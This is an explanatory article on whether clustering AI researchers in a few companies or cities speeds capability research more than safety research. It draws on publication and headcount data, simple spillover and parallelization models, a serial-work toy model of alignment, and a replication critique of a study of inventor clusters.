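# Whether concentrating researchers speeds AI capability progress more than AI safety work

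## What the question asks, and where the researchers work

Research concentration is the degree to which a field's researchers work in few organisations or few places. Artificial intelligence (AI) research is quite concentrated. A handful of companies train the most capable systems, and the best known of them have their main offices in San Francisco or London. People who work near one another may learn faster, so concentration may speed up a field's progress. But AI research has two aims, and one can advance without the other. Some researchers make AI systems more capable, while others try to ensure that the systems behave as intended. If concentration helps the first group more, it makes AI powerful sooner than it makes AI safe. People who worry about AI risk have a reason to welcome concentration if it helps the safety researchers more.

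No published study appears to have directly compared how much concentrating researchers speeds AI capability progress with how much it speeds safety work. The answer has to come from indirect evidence, and it depends on how one defines "concentration" and "safety".

### Terms

Researchers can be concentrated in one organisation or in one place, and the two need separate treatment because they let researchers share different things. Colleagues in a company can share code, computers and trade secrets, even if its offices are on three continents. Researchers at twenty small laboratories in one city share conversation, friends and job offers, which may also be very valuable.

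Capability research is work that mainly enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, such as a training method that lets a model write longer programs. Safety research is work that mainly makes AI systems behave as intended, or detects when they don't. It includes interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand.

Some projects advance both safety and capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers the judges would like more probable. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes a model more helpful to its users. A company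 that wanted only to sell a better chatbot would have good reason to work on it.

Of the 80 company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 31 concern human feedback. Counting them all as capability research would cut the number of safety papers by 39%. That would go too far, since some of this work studies how people could supervise systems whose output they can no longer judge for themselves. But anyone who counts safety research has to decide how to classify a very large number of ambiguous papers, and Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two kinds of work.

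### Why the relative speed matters

Relative speed is the pace of safety research divided by the pace of capability research. The idea that this ratio matters, and not only whether technology advances, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that people have little hope of stopping technological development but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build such weapons.

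Differential progress means advancing risk-reducing work faster than the work that creates the risk. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a principle for people who fund and govern research. According to the paper, one technology can lower the risk from another by making that technology safer, by defending against its harms without altering it, or by replacing it with something that brings similar benefits. Most AI safety research tries to make the risky technology itself safer, so the people who do it often need access to that technology.

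A change that speeds up both fields equally can still make a difference. Suppose capability research will reach a dangerous level in ten years and safety research needs twelve years to be ready for it. The world is then exposed for two years. If both fields move twice as fast, they take five and six years instead, and the exposure shrinks to one year.

The speed-up looks less beneficial if a legislature needs eight years to pass a workable law and set up an inspectorate. At the original speed, the law is in place two years before the danger arrives, but at the doubled speed it comes three years too late. Anything that doesn't speed up with research, such as courts, treaties and experience with systems already in use, falls further behind when both kinds of research accelerate. The relative speed of capability and safety research is the right place to start, but an argument about concentration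 also needs to account for how fast both are moving.

### Four changes that people call concentration

"Concentrating researchers" can mean gathering capability researchers, gathering safety researchers, putting both under one roof, or merging and splitting whole organisations. Evidence about one of these is often of little use in judging the others. Each needs to be compared with what the same people would have done if they had stayed dispersed.

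Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of the concentration of capability researchers. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to the stock-market filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Citing an amended filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase should not be credited to having more colleagues, since by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code contributions.

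The same problem arises in less extreme cases. A growing laboratory also gets more money, more computing power and its pick of applicants, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from whatever people gain by working together. Also, not every new hire adds to concentration. Hiring an engineer from a rival or a university moves someone from one AI group to another, but hiring one from a bank makes the field larger.

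For safety researchers, the alternative to a large group is usually a university department or a small non-profit. The useful comparison is with how fast the same person would have worked there on the same sort of problem. But a would-be safety researcher who finds no group to join may take a job in capability research or leave AI, so concentration can change how many people do safety research as well as how fast they work. Concentration speeds up safety work relative to capability work only if safety researchers gain more from it than capability researchers do.

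Judging the effect of putting safety and capability researchers in one organisation requires two comparisons. One is with how the safety researchers would have fared at an institution that doesn't train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The other is with how the capability researchers would have fared without safety colleagues in the same organisation. Human feedback training shows that each group can help the other.

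Working in the same building does not guarantee safety researchers a share of the company's resources, either. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised safety research 20% of its computing power. Within a year the team had dissolved and both men had left, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. A study that recorded only who worked in the same building would have left out the team's access to computing power, which mattered most to it.

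Mergers and splits change the number of competitors as well as the number of colleagues. In April 2023, Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. People who used to share results may become rivals after a split, and rivalry can speed up both companies even as each loses access to the other's ideas. So the comparison has to include how competitors react, which mostly doesn't matter for the other three versions of the question. Whether anyone should split a laboratory for safety's sake is a separate and contested question.

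These questions can have different answers. A shared building for small safety groups could raise the relative speed, while a merger of two frontier companies could lower it.

### Where the papers come from

Published papers offer the best public data on where both kinds of research take place. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find possible safety papers, then used a language model to filter out about two-thirds of those, leaving 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability".

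Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, because many AI papers have authors from several institutions and would otherwise be counted more than once. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. Counted this way, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255.

| January 2020 to March 2025, fractional counts | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
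|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| Other generative AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations to all these papers | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the other figures in the table. Strauss and colleagues label the second row's figures, 3,140 and 1,272, as "all generative AI", but the row evidently leaves out the safety papers, because adding them gives exactly the totals of 3,578 and 1,527 that appear elsewhere in the same work.

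On these numbers, safety research looks somewhat more corporate than the rest of the field, but it would be a mistake to read much into the gap.

The sample covers six selected universities and five selected companies, and adding another of either would change every share. Secrecy matters more, because companies have stronger reasons to hide a method that makes their models better than one that makes them safer, and whatever they hide is not counted.

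If companies withheld three in ten of their non-safety results and published all their safety results, their true count of non-safety papers would be about 1,830 instead of 1,272, and their share of non-safety research would match their 37% share of safety research. This is plausible, since Strauss and colleagues saw some decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. But companies also keep safety results secret. Delaney and colleagues mention that companies don't want to help people defeat their safeguards, and that safety work has commercial value when it also improves a product. Because unknown amounts of both kinds of research are missing, the data cannot show whether companies do a larger share of safety or non-safety research.

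Concentration is easier to see within the company group. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63%, and Microsoft for another 369. OpenAI and Anthropic have only 64 and 62, but other researchers cite them heavily. An average OpenAI paper has 278 citations, compared with 22 for an average university paper. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. Counting citations instead of papers therefore makes a fairly dispersed field look concentrated in three companies.

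Strauss and colleagues also define safety broadly. Their category includes bias, privacy, policy and the social effects of products already on sale, and much of that falls outside safety research as defined here. The 2024 mapping by Delaney and colleagues is narrower and is now mainly of historical interest. They looked for technical work on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, published between January 2022 and July 2024 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. Besides the 31 papers on human feedback, they found 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness (how models cope with unusual inputs), 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 11 in five smaller categories. They found none on risks from several AI systems interacting, and none on methods for limiting the harm that a misaligned system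 could do.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a cruder method to give some idea of the trend since then. Finke gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, running up to 2025, and had it estimate whether each concerned safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the search had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many safety posts, which may partly explain the fall. Another objected that frontier companies seldom publish the work that improves their best models, so counting publications can't show how they divide their effort.

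### How many people

Headcounts would avoid the problem of unpublished work, but the companies do not release them. The broadest recent estimate comes from the column already mentioned, first published as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The firm identified 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, and 119 of the 373 were at Anthropic.

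That is a little over 3%, but the percentage compares safety staff with all employees, including people in sales and finance. If a third of the employees did research, the same 373 people would make up a tenth of the research staff. No public source gives the number of capability researchers, so the ratio that matters most here is unknown. The count of safety staff is also uncertain. Glass.ai included participants in bug bounty schemes and safety fellows on temporary contracts, and it may have missed people whose profiles don't mention safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint's columnist that the estimate was too low, but none would supply a better one. Anthropic replied that safety work runs through all its main teams, which extends the problem of the grey area to job titles.

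Outside the companies, the usual method is to list organisations and estimate each one's staff from its website and publications. A September 2025 count gives roughly 620 full-time technical safety staff in 68 active organisations, and nearly 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. The count is probably low because it omits academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. It also contains at least one duplicate entry.

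The same count assigns only 40 people to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI, because it includes only teams that work full time on technical safety. Anthropic's figure is a third of the one from Glass.ai six months later. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but definitions probably explain more. On the narrow count, companies employ about one in seven technical safety researchers. Using the Glass.ai figure instead raises the share to about four in ten. The true share could lie outside that range, because the two methods have little in common.

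More than half the organisations on the 2025 list have five people or fewer. Frontier capability research can't have so many small groups, because the computation for training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Delaney and colleagues. Universities do plenty of capability research on smaller models, as the paper counts show. But at the frontier, safety researchers can choose between large companies and small groups, a choice capability researchers mostly lack. How safety researchers should spread themselves between companies is a separate debate.

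### Cities and changes of employer

There are no good figures by city for capability or safety researchers. Neither the paper counts nor the Glass.ai estimate gives researchers' locations, and a company's total cannot be used as a city's total. Google DeepMind, for example, has researchers in both London and California.

The locations of universities and head offices roughly indicate where researchers work. Stanford and Berkeley, in the San Francisco Bay Area, produced 1,249 of the 3,578 university papers (35%) in the sample of Strauss and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Among safety organisations outside the companies, METR and Redwood Research are based in Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in London. These four account for about 110 of the people in the 2025 count, though some may not live near the head office. Capability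 and safety research thus both have a strong presence in the Bay Area and London, which makes it hard to tell how much safety researchers gain from one another and how much they gain from living near capability researchers.

There is even less evidence on researchers changing employers. Fortune (2025) names a few prominent researchers who joined Anthropic from OpenAI and Google, but these examples can't show how often people move or whether safety researchers move more than others. Strauss and colleagues say that academics constantly go to company laboratories and back, but they don't count these moves. They found surprisingly few joint papers between the companies and the universities.

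Contracts can slow researchers' moves between companies. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some of its AI researchers to noncompete clauses that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Such clauses can delay researchers from taking what they know to a competitor, even one nearby, so a city full of AI companies may be less concentrated, in the sense that affects the speed of research, than its office locations suggest.

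## How concentration can change the speed of two kinds of research

A small model helps to show when concentration would favour one kind of research over the other. Suppose that a researcher's yearly output depends on how many people from the same field work in the surrounding group, which could be a company or a city. If c is the size of that group, a simple way to write this is

output per researcher = b × c^e

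Here b is what the researcher would produce alone, and c^e means c raised to the power e. The exponent e is the spillover elasticity, the percentage rise in output per researcher when the group grows by one percent. It measures knowledge spillovers, the gains a researcher gets from what nearby researchers know or do. Colleagues make no difference if e is 0, while doubling the group doubles each researcher's output if e is 1.

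Safety and capability research can have different elasticities, so call them s and k. Each field's pace is its number of researchers multiplied by output per researcher, and relative speed is the ratio of the two paces. Now suppose both fields gather into larger groups, by the same factor, while nobody joins or leaves either field. The headcounts and the two values of b stay the same, so relative speed changes only through c^s divided by c^k, which equals

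c^(s − k)

Only the difference between the elasticities matters. Strong spillovers that help both fields equally leave relative speed where it was.

If the groups grow tenfold, say from five people to fifty, and capability research has an elasticity of 0.0676, each capability researcher produces about 17% more, because 10 to the power 0.0676 is about 1.17. That elasticity is an estimate for American inventors. Safety research has no such estimate, and the values 0.03 and 0.10 in the table are invented.

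| Safety elasticity | Output per safety researcher | Output per capability researcher | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (invented) | +7% | +17% | −8% |
| 0.0676 (same as capability) | +17% | +17% | no change |
| 0.10 (invented) | +26% | +17% | +8% |

Even this much concentration changes relative speed by only 8% in either direction. To halve relative speed, the elasticity for capability research would have to exceed that for safety research by 0.30, which is more than four times the elasticity estimated for inventors. If AI researchers gain about as much from their neighbours as inventors do, spillovers alone probably have a modest effect on relative speed.

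But concentration is unlikely to enlarge research groups in both fields by the same factor. Many independent safety organisations are tiny, so a shared building could easily put their researchers in a group ten times as large. A frontier company with thousands of employees has much less room to grow. If safety groups grow tenfold with the low elasticity of 0.03, and capability groups only double with the higher elasticity of 0.0676, output per researcher rises by 7% in safety and 5% in capability. Safety research then speeds up by 2% relative to capability research, despite its weaker spillovers, because its groups grow more.

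If safety and capability researchers share an organisation, each group may also learn from the other, so the model needs four elasticities instead of two. Safety researchers might gain a lot from working near the people who train AI models, or capability researchers might gain more from the safety researchers. Human feedback training is a reason to think capability researchers could gain more.

### Duplicated effort

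Adding up what individuals produce overstates a field's progress if two of them produce the same thing. Economists deal with this in the research production function, an equation for how quickly a given number of researchers advances a technology. Earlier growth models had implied that a permanently larger research effort would make an economy grow permanently faster. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a version of the equation that has since become common:

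growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level the technology has already reached, and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 3/4.

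Computer chips show why the two exponents are easy to confuse. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They conclude that ideas have become harder to find, which is the effect β measures. But if λ is 3/4 because the extra researchers partly repeat one another's work, 18 times the researchers provide only about nine times the useful effort, so ideas have become harder to find by a smaller factor.

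Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results and 3/4 as a check, and say that economists have no consensus on the value. λ could be above 1 if researchers make one another more productive, a possibility they credit to the economist Michael Kremer. They expect λ to be lower in the short run, since there is little time to find separate work for everyone when a field doubles within a year.

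A value of λ taken from growing fields may not apply directly here. Duplicated work lowers progress per researcher in a growing field, but the field may also have to hire less talented people, which has the same effect. Moving existing researchers closer together doesn't change how talented they are, so only duplication matters when headcounts are fixed.

Duplication can also reduce the gains from spillovers. If colleagues make each researcher 17% more productive, the field in effect has 17% more researchers, and some of that extra effort will duplicate other people's work. With λ at 3/4, the field speeds up by 12% instead of 17%. The formula for relative speed must then multiply each field's elasticity by its own λ. Suppose both fields have an elasticity of 0.0676, with invented λ values of 3/4 for capability research and 1/2 for safety research. A tenfold gathering then speeds up capability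 research by 12% and safety research by 8%, so relative speed falls by 4% even though individual researchers in the two fields gain equally.

Concentrating researchers may change λ itself. Within one company, researchers can look up which experiments their colleagues have already tried, and managers can stop two teams from doing the same work. Rival companies in one city may each run the same experiment in secret. So concentrating researchers in one organisation is more likely to reduce duplication than concentrating them in one place.

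Sharing results isn't always enough to prevent duplicated work, even within an organisation. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rewriting a software library with shared notes and shared access to finished attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents had each built the same two features, and the second versions added nothing to the best score. The first overlap arose before either attempt was visible. In the second, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. People in an office may avoid some of this waste by asking one another what they plan to do next, and sitting close together presumably makes that easier.

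Research done in parallel can be faster even when some of the work is duplicated. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories that shared their findings reached accuracy milestones sooner than one laboratory working alone, although they repeated some of each other's work and cost $280 in total instead of $92. A field with enough money can therefore accept duplication in exchange for speed. Capability research at frontier companies has far more money than safety research does, so it can better afford to work this way.

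### A ceiling on how many can usefully work at once

If λ stays the same however large the field becomes, enough researchers could advance a technology at any speed. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible.

He first distinguishes producing goods from producing ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But if two research teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Doubling the number of researchers therefore helps only as far as people can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

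Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers will double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra engineers cannot remove the wait between steps.

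He uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, including tools such as the simulator and Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. Today's tools therefore limit how much effort a field can absorb, although better tools can raise that limit later. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, credited to Trammell, suggests a more gradual limit. Researchers may do the easily divided tasks first, which leaves harder-to-divide work for those who join later and lowers λ as the field grows.

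Trammell developed the argument for a future in which AI systems do AI research and their number grows very quickly. What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never gets in the way, and the usual models' prediction of ever faster progress survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology under study, progress still becomes ever faster, but the acceleration is slower.
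- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

The ceiling has probably mattered less for human researchers. Trammell thinks fields have usually had too few researchers to reach it. But if only one of the two fields has reached its ceiling, the simple model's result can change direction. If capability research is at its ceiling, making each researcher 17% more productive adds nothing. Safety research, still below its own ceiling, gains 7% from a tenfold gathering even with the low elasticity of 0.03, so relative speed rises by 7% instead of falling by 8% as in the table. If only safety research is at its ceiling, relative speed falls by about 14%, whatever safety research's elasticity.

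Either field could plausibly reach a ceiling first. Capability research has many more people, and it depends on training runs in which later computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each one. Safety research has fewer people, but parts of it may offer fewer well-defined tasks to hand out. Nobody has measured either ceiling. Concentrating researchers could also raise a ceiling by giving them shared tools and an easy way to agree on who does what. A single company can do more of this than a city can.

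Larger groups also have more coordinating to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes Brooks's law, which comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, as communication overhead that grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to communicate, and a hundred people form 4,950. But researchers can share a building without all joining the same project. Ten teams of five on one corridor can pick up ideas from each other without all the coordination that a single team of fifty would need.

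Recent experiments with AI agents give some idea of how quickly the returns from parallel work can shrink. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent built software either alone or with helpers running the same model. Across three generations of models, the helpers raised its score on one set of tasks by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.2 times the cost. With equal budgets, the agent with helpers scored no higher than the agent alone.

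*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four research and programming tasks. They raised the average best score on one of these tasks by 21%, but the second half of the budget improved it by only 1.2%. The extra agents brought no gain on the task closest to capability research, which was improving the training of a small language model. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks, but progress still levelled off.

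Such experiments probably overstate the limits for human groups. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes. As Trammell says, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Gathering people with different training should produce less duplication than running one model four times. The agents also worked on short tasks with a score to improve, and much safety research has no such score.

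### Safety work that must happen in order

The simple model treats each field as a single quantity of work. Some research is parallelisable, meaning that more people can finish it sooner by dividing it. Other research is serial, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so extra people don't shorten it. This difference is the main reason a change that speeds up both fields equally on average may still be harmful.

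In 2022 a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, proposed a toy model of this. It assumes that aligning an advanced AI system will take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 form four 25-year chains, which adding people cannot shorten.

If everyone worked effectively, 40 people could complete the programme in 25 years, with four working on the chains and 36 on the 180 five-year pieces. A forty-first person would not help them finish sooner. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the serial share of a task limits how much parallel work can speed it up. The toy model also covers a much less efficient field, in which 1,800 people spend ten years on the divisible part, but only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. This wastes a great deal of labour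 but does not delay the programme, provided that the chains take longer than the divisible part.

If advanced AI is 26 years away, the chains finish with a year to spare. In the author's example, speeding up AI by two years is fatal even if safety researchers get all 900 years of divisible work in exchange, because the chains take 25 years and only 24 would remain.

The 17% speed-up from the earlier example has the same effect. In the research production function, with a constant number of researchers, a 17% faster pace divides the time needed to reach any level of technology by 1.17, however quickly ideas get harder to find. The 26 years shrink to about 22.3. If safety researchers also become 17% more productive, but only in the divisible work, relative speed measured by average output hardly changes. But the chains still take 25 years, so they finish almost three years too late. To finish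 in time, each chain must run about 12% faster.

A gathering much smaller than tenfold would use up the spare year. A 4% faster pace of capability research is enough, and with an elasticity of 0.0676 that requires capability groups to grow by a little under 80%. The result is this sensitive because it assumes 26 years until advanced AI. With 40 years, the chains would have plenty of time even after a 17% speed-up, and with 20 years they would have too little even without any gathering.

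Gathering researchers can speed up serial work too, because they can still complete each step in a chain faster. A conversation at lunch might save someone months on a wrong approach, even if assigning a second person to the same step would not have helped. For the chains to run 12% faster after a tenfold gathering, their spillover elasticity must be about 0.05, which is below the estimate for inventors. If the chains' elasticity were 0.06, their relative speed would fall by nearly 2%, but they would still finish in time because of the spare year. The outcome in this model depends on the elasticity of the slowest safety work, which an average over all safety researchers could hide.

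The toy model's author would probably expect a low value. The author sees typical serial work as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, and compares it to Einstein's development of general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Such work may require a few people to withdraw for years, or even a new generation trained on flawed concepts but young enough to replace them. Working closer to colleagues might do little to shorten that process.

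#### How much of the work is really serial?

The toy model's numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial, and the model's author says the real picture is more complicated. One critic objected that the historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can be split among many people, as its rapid progress in wartime shows. If aligning AI turns out to be mostly engineering, a large concentration of safety researchers could do it quickly.

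A defender of the model replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once someone knows, many engineers could help. On this view, the serial part comes first, and a larger group helps little until that part is done.

Safety research today includes both kinds of work. The toy model's author thinks research divides more easily the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. That would include tests for dangerous capabilities and much of the work on human feedback. These make up half of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, so faster publication of such papers would be weak evidence that the chains, if they exist, are moving faster.

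Some critics doubt that safety needs long chains of research steps that must be done in order. Practical alignment methods without a full theory behind them might be good enough for AI systems around human level, and people could then use those systems to help align their successors. If that works, the argument for protecting serial time is much weaker.

Capability research may also have serial parts. If colleagues cannot shorten the waits for training runs, new chips or basic insights, gathering researchers brings advanced AI closer by less than the 17% figure implies. If half of the 26 years is spent on such waits, a 17% speed-up of the other half leaves 24.1 years, still too few for the chains to finish. If three-quarters is waiting, about 25.1 years remain and the chains just finish. The case for worrying is therefore strongest for people who think that larger versions of current systems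 will be enough to reach advanced AI, with few new ideas to wait for.

Critics also question whether safety researchers can use all the years before advanced AI equally well. Some chains of safety research may not advance until better models exist. One commenter pointed to early work on image recognition, where small networks trained on handwritten digits learned features that people couldn't interpret, while larger networks trained on photographs learned features that were mostly interpretable. In such cases, faster capability research shortens the wait for the next step in safety research, and safety researchers lose fewer useful years if advanced AI arrives earlier.

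Another possible reply is that having advanced systems to study would attract more talent and money to alignment. The toy model's author doubts this, and argues that it would not be enough even if it happened, because at best a handful of years would remain by then. A larger field could finish a lot of divisible work in that time, but not 25 years of work that has to be done in sequence.

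## What studies of clusters and colleagues have found about speed

The model's 17% gain from a tenfold increase in concentration depends on a single spillover elasticity, 0.0676, from a study of American inventors. A replication accepted in 2026 by the journal that published the study leaves open whether concentration caused any of the inventors' gain. Economists studying scientists who suddenly lost or gained colleagues mostly found small local effects or none, although losing a co-author clearly hurts a scientist's output. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI researchers.

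### Inventors in large clusters

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti followed 109,846 inventors through American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. He chose the top tenth of inventors by number of patents because people who patent often can be followed from year to year. He placed each inventor in one of 179 city regions by home address and in one of five research fields, such as computer science or semiconductors, by patent. A cluster is one field in one city region, and its size for any inventor in it is the number of other inventors there, including those outside the top tenth.

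Moretti estimates that a 10% larger cluster is associated with about 0.67% more patents per inventor per year. Because large clusters such as the San Francisco Bay Area attract talented people, he compared each inventor with the same person in other years. He also controlled for the employer, for anything that affected a whole city in a given year (such as a new airport), for a city's lasting strengths in particular fields, and for national trends in each field and technology. The estimate therefore comes from inventors who move and from local fields that grow or shrink faster than others in the same city.

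The published article gives this elasticity as 0.0676 (standard error 0.0139) in its main results, 0.0669 in another table and 0.0662 in a later calculation. The 2021 working paper has the same inconsistency between its text and its abstract. Michael Wiebe (2026) found the cause while replicating the study for *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. Many patents have several owners or fields, and Moretti's code matches them to inventors partly at random, so each run produces a slightly different dataset. With a fixed matching rule, Wiebe gets 0.0588. A cluster ten times larger would then raise output per inventor by 14.5% instead of 17%. This problem is minor compared with the others he found.

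Moretti used his elasticity to estimate how much the clustering of inventors adds to the country's patent output. In 2007 the Bay Area had 26% of all computer science inventors. Spreading these inventors evenly over the 179 city regions would cut the number of computer science patents by 13.34%, because those in large clusters would lose more than those in small clusters would gain. Across all five fields the loss would be 11.2%. Moving each cluster halfway towards the average size would reduce patents by only 2.5%, so on these figures a field could disperse a good deal before it slowed down much.

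He also estimated how much one company speeds up its neighbours. Microsoft's presence raised the output of other computer science inventors in Seattle by 8%, because Microsoft made up most of the cluster. Cisco's presence in the Bay Area raised its neighbours' output by only 0.2%. By these estimates, one more AI company in San Francisco would speed up the others very little.

#### Did the clusters cause the patents?

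Companies in large clusters may hire inventors who were about to do well anyway, in which case an inventor's output should start to climb before the move. Moretti tested this by adding to the model the size of the inventor's cluster in each of the five years before and after. Future cluster size made no detectable difference to present output. Patents rose in the year cluster size changed, and most of the gain remained five years later. A second version of the test, using only inventors who had moved between cities once, gave similar results.

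Local subsidies could also bias the estimate. If a city pays biotechnology companies to come, the cluster grows, but the same money may also make its inventors more productive by buying them better equipment. Moretti therefore used companies' growth elsewhere as an instrument, meaning a source of change in cluster size that is unrelated to local conditions. Microsoft, for example, had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. When the company expanded in the rest of the country, it was likely to expand in Boston too, whatever was happening to Boston's other computer scientists. With this instrument, Moretti estimated an elasticity of 0.0491, close to his main result.

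Wiebe found errors in all of these tests. In the test with five years on either side, the code treated the last year in which an inventor had patented as the previous calendar year, even when it was earlier. Once he corrects this, the estimate is no longer statistically significant, as Wiebe explains in *Moretti replication published in AER*. In the version for movers, the figure for the year of the move reflected cluster size in every year, so it didn't isolate the jump in size that came from moving. A corrected version shows no effect. The instrument should use the year-to-year change within a city, but the code had not sorted the data by city and sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. The corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

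Clusters may still have an effect. Wiebe notes that patents may record some moves wrongly, which would make a real effect look smaller. The correlation between cluster size and patents also remains after all of Moretti's controls. But the tests meant to show the direction of causation no longer do so, and the 17% figure is best read as the gain if the whole correlation were causal.

#### More patents, but weaker ones

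Moretti reported that inventors in larger clusters also produce better patents, as measured by how often later patents cite them. Many patents have no citations, and zero has no logarithm, so his code added 0.00001 to each count. This makes the step from no citations to one count for far more than the step from one to ten. Wiebe used a method that doesn't require adding a number, and corrected how the code divided credit among co-inventors. With these changes, the effect reverses, and citations per patent fall by about 0.8% when a cluster grows by 10%.

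One possible reason is that big companies in big cities file weak patents for use in lawsuits. Total citations, which reflect both the number of patents and their quality, still rise with cluster size. Using the same method for both, Wiebe estimates an elasticity of 0.08 for total citations and 0.12 for the number of patents, so adjusting for quality removes roughly a third of the apparent gain. A study of AI that only counted papers could overstate the benefit of concentration in the same way.

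Another correction makes the gains from clustering look larger. Moretti found much the same elasticity in clusters of all sizes, but his code left out a term that allows small and large clusters to have different baseline levels of output. With that term included, the elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest. Doubling the size of a cluster would then raise output per inventor by about 1% in the smallest quarter and about 10% in the largest. If AI research followed this pattern, bringing together a few five-person safety groups might achieve little until the combined group was quite large. That would weaken the earlier argument that safety research gains more from concentration because its groups have more room to grow.

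### Who gains, and in which fields

Moretti's estimate for the top tenth of inventors doesn't apply to inventors in general. The table lists his elasticities for wider and narrower groups, and the effect each implies for a tenfold increase in cluster size if the relationship is causal.

| Inventors, by total patents | Elasticity | Output per inventor after a tenfold gathering |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | +4% |
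| Top 25% | 0.037 | +9% |
| Top 10% | 0.067 | +17% |
| Top 5% | 0.102 | +26% |
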